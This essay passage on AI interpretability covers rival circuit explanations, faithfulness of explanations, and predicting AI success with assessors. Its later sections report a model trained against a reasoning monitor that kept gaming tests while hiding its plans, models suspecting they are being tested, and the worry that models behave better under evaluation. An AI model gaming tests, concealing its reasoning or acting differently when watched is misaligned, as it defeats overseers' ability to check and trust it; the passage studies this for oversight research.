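The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. A network can compute XOR as "at least one input is on, but not both", or as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". For each candidate algorithm, the researchers look for neurons whose activity could represent its intermediate steps. They then change that activity and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159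 different places or arrangements.

Many of these rival explanations presumably differ only in a neuron or a cut-off point, so the totals overstate the variety. But the two algorithms have different intermediate steps, and the tests gave no grounds for preferring either. Increasing the layer size from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This offers some hope for language models, which have to use the same neurons for many tasks.

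More interventions can also help rule out explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either part alone reproduces every output, and the two are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. If the input is 0 and a researcher forces B to 1, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that mentions only A predicts 0. Forcing A to 1 refutes the explanation that mentions only B in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that includes both parts.

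The second strategy already used interventions, though, and 159 matches remained. Those interventions changed only the neurons that had a role in the explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should also have to show that the parts an explanation leaves out make no difference.

Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, but researchers can look for examples of the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found that changing the inputs while keeping the task the same produced circuits with different parts. These circuits were interchangeable, so the differences may not matter much. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

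*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) suggests that whether only one set of neurons can produce a model's answer may vary from question to question. The researchers tested every subset of the group of neurons that an ordinary analysis would report. When the model was unsure, several subsets were often each enough to produce the answer, but this was less common when it was confident.

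Circuits also differ with the level of detail, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Circuits made of large components, such as whole layers, are much the same across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but change from example to example.

### Does there have to be one right explanation?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation is adequate if it lets people predict and control the model. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

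This works as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions about everything the user wants to do. In the network with parts A and B, the explanation that mentions only A is fine for predicting outputs. But if an engineer relied on it to switch the behaviour off, they would disable A and the network would carry on using B. So someone who cares only about control still has a reason to prefer the explanation with both parts. If two explanations make the same predictions about every possible intervention, it's less clear that the choice between them matters.

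Ayonrinde and Jaburi think an explanation must be more than useful. They argue that a network that does well on new examples must have learned some of the structure of its task, and that this structure is already an explanation of what the network does, which the researcher has to extract. A description is faithful if it matches the network's activity step by step, not just its final output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. Physics makes accurate predictions about new phenomena, which would be a miracle if its theories were nowhere near true. They apply the argument first to networks, whose success suggests that they represent real features of the world, and then to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation keeps predicting the activity in each layer and the effects of interventions, its being completely wrong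 would be an extraordinary coincidence.

The network that predicted planets' positions almost perfectly without having learned Newton's law of gravity is a counterexample to the first application. The second application is stronger because it requires success at every layer, but the 159 matches in the XOR network nearly met that requirement, and they couldn't all be right. A defender could answer that "approximately right" leaves room for several descriptions. That seems fair, but then the argument doesn't support Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further claim that the explanation inside a network is unique.

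In a companion paper on rival explanations, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research groups that studied how networks carry out the same mathematical task and proposed contradictory mechanisms. They recommend judging explanations partly by how well they predict data not used to build them, and by whether they are hard to vary, meaning that any small change would make them fit worse or become more complicated. By this standard, "always outputs 0" is a better account of the sealed machine than "outputs 0 until press 1,001", because the number 1,001 could just as well be 1,002.

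Even a unique explanation might be one that nobody can follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts that a model relies on but people can't understand, even with help, "alien concepts". They define "explanatory optimism" as the view that few or none of the concepts important to a model's behaviour are alien. They conjecture this without arguing for it, though they think interpretability can't succeed without some version of it. The number lists that carried a preference for owls are a mild case of this problem. Researchers could locate the signal, but "the digits at which differently prompted teachers diverge" is not a concept anyone would have had before.

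A finite description certainly captures all the information that a language model uses. It is still an open question whether a finite list of *nameable* items could do so, and the best current lists for large language models don't.

### What a model writes and how it behaves in tests

A model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong, though asking for one takes less work than looking inside. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two for addition. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, and another computes that the last digit is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is how people explain addition in the texts Haiku learned from, but the graph shows a different method.

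Many newer models write out their reasoning *before* they answer. This is better evidence, because a model can use what it has written. But it doesn't have to write down everything it uses, and training can make it leave out more. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to take a shortcut, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning but still often took the shortcuts.

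Anyone listing the model's cues from its written reasoning would have seen many of them mentioned less often and might have concluded that the model had stopped using them. Written reasoning can therefore reveal a cue the model uses, but a cue's absence from it is poor evidence that the model doesn't use that cue. To find out whether the model still takes a shortcut, a researcher has to check its actions, for instance by removing the shortcut and seeing whether the model can still do the task.

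Actions pose a separate problem because researchers mostly observe them in tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) includes auditing models before release among the main parts of oversight. But models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested, as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in some of its safety evaluations in 2025.

The list of cues may therefore need to include signs that the situation is a test. Their influence is unusually hard to check, because a test can't easily include a condition that isn't a test. Pfungst could send everyone who knew the answer out of the courtyard, but an evaluator can only make a test look more like ordinary use and hope that no signs of testing remain.

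Such remarks don't show that a model's suspicion changed its behaviour, or even that the model can recognise tests. If it voiced the suspicion just as often in ordinary use, the suspicion would carry no information about whether a test was under way. To find out whether the suspicion affects behaviour, researchers could look for the internal activity that represents it and suppress that activity, as they did with Texas. This would work only if they had found the right features.

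### Predicting success without understanding the model

For some purposes, people only need to know whether a model's result will be correct and safe, not what the model will do or why. Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), propose making predicting this its own field of research. They give the example of a passenger in a self-driving car, who can't predict every turn of the wheel and doesn't need to, but wants to know before setting off whether the car will arrive safely.

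They imagine six driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger with a map and a weather report can tell when to trust them. The success of two more depends on both factors in a fairly simple way. The last two fail in patterns that neither factor predicts well. A careful passenger would much rather have one of the first four, even though all six succeed equally often.

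Zhou and colleagues call a program that makes such predictions an assessor. It learns from records of when a system succeeded and failed, and doesn't need access to the system's inside. They measure how unpredictable a system is by the smallest error that any assessor of a given type can achieve. One common measure of error is the Brier score, the average of

$$(f-o)^2$$

where f is the forecast probability of success, and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

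Another of their examples is a system that sends each customer complaint to one of five departments. A system that always picks the same department might be right 15% of the time, but an assessor given the correct department for each complaint can predict every success and failure, for a perfect score of 0. A system that picks at random is right 20% of the time, and the best any assessor can do is forecast a 20% chance of success for every complaint, which scores 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. The random system is more accurate on average but less predictable.

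According to Zhou and colleagues, success and safety are often easier to predict than behaviour because one can define the outcome broadly enough. A car can reach its destination through many combinations of steering and braking, all of which count as success. Some uncertainty remains whatever the assessor knows, such as whether another driver will suddenly swerve. More work can reduce the uncertainty that comes from missing information or a poor assessor. A company can already use forecasts of success to send each task to the cheapest language model that is likely to get it right, or to refuse the task if none is.

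Before he knew about the head movements, Pfungst already had something like an assessor, the rule that Hans was right when the questioner knew the answer. This rule was enough to decide when to trust the horse's arithmetic, but it would have failed with a questioner who knew the answer and kept perfectly still.

An assessor has the same weakness, since it learns which conditions have accompanied success so far. It's most useful where failures are common enough to learn from and future conditions resemble past ones. It can learn little about dangerous behaviour that a model has rarely or never shown. If the model also behaves better when its input looks like a test, the assessor's records will come from the wrong conditions, and collecting more of them will raise its confidence without making its predictions about ordinary use more accurate.
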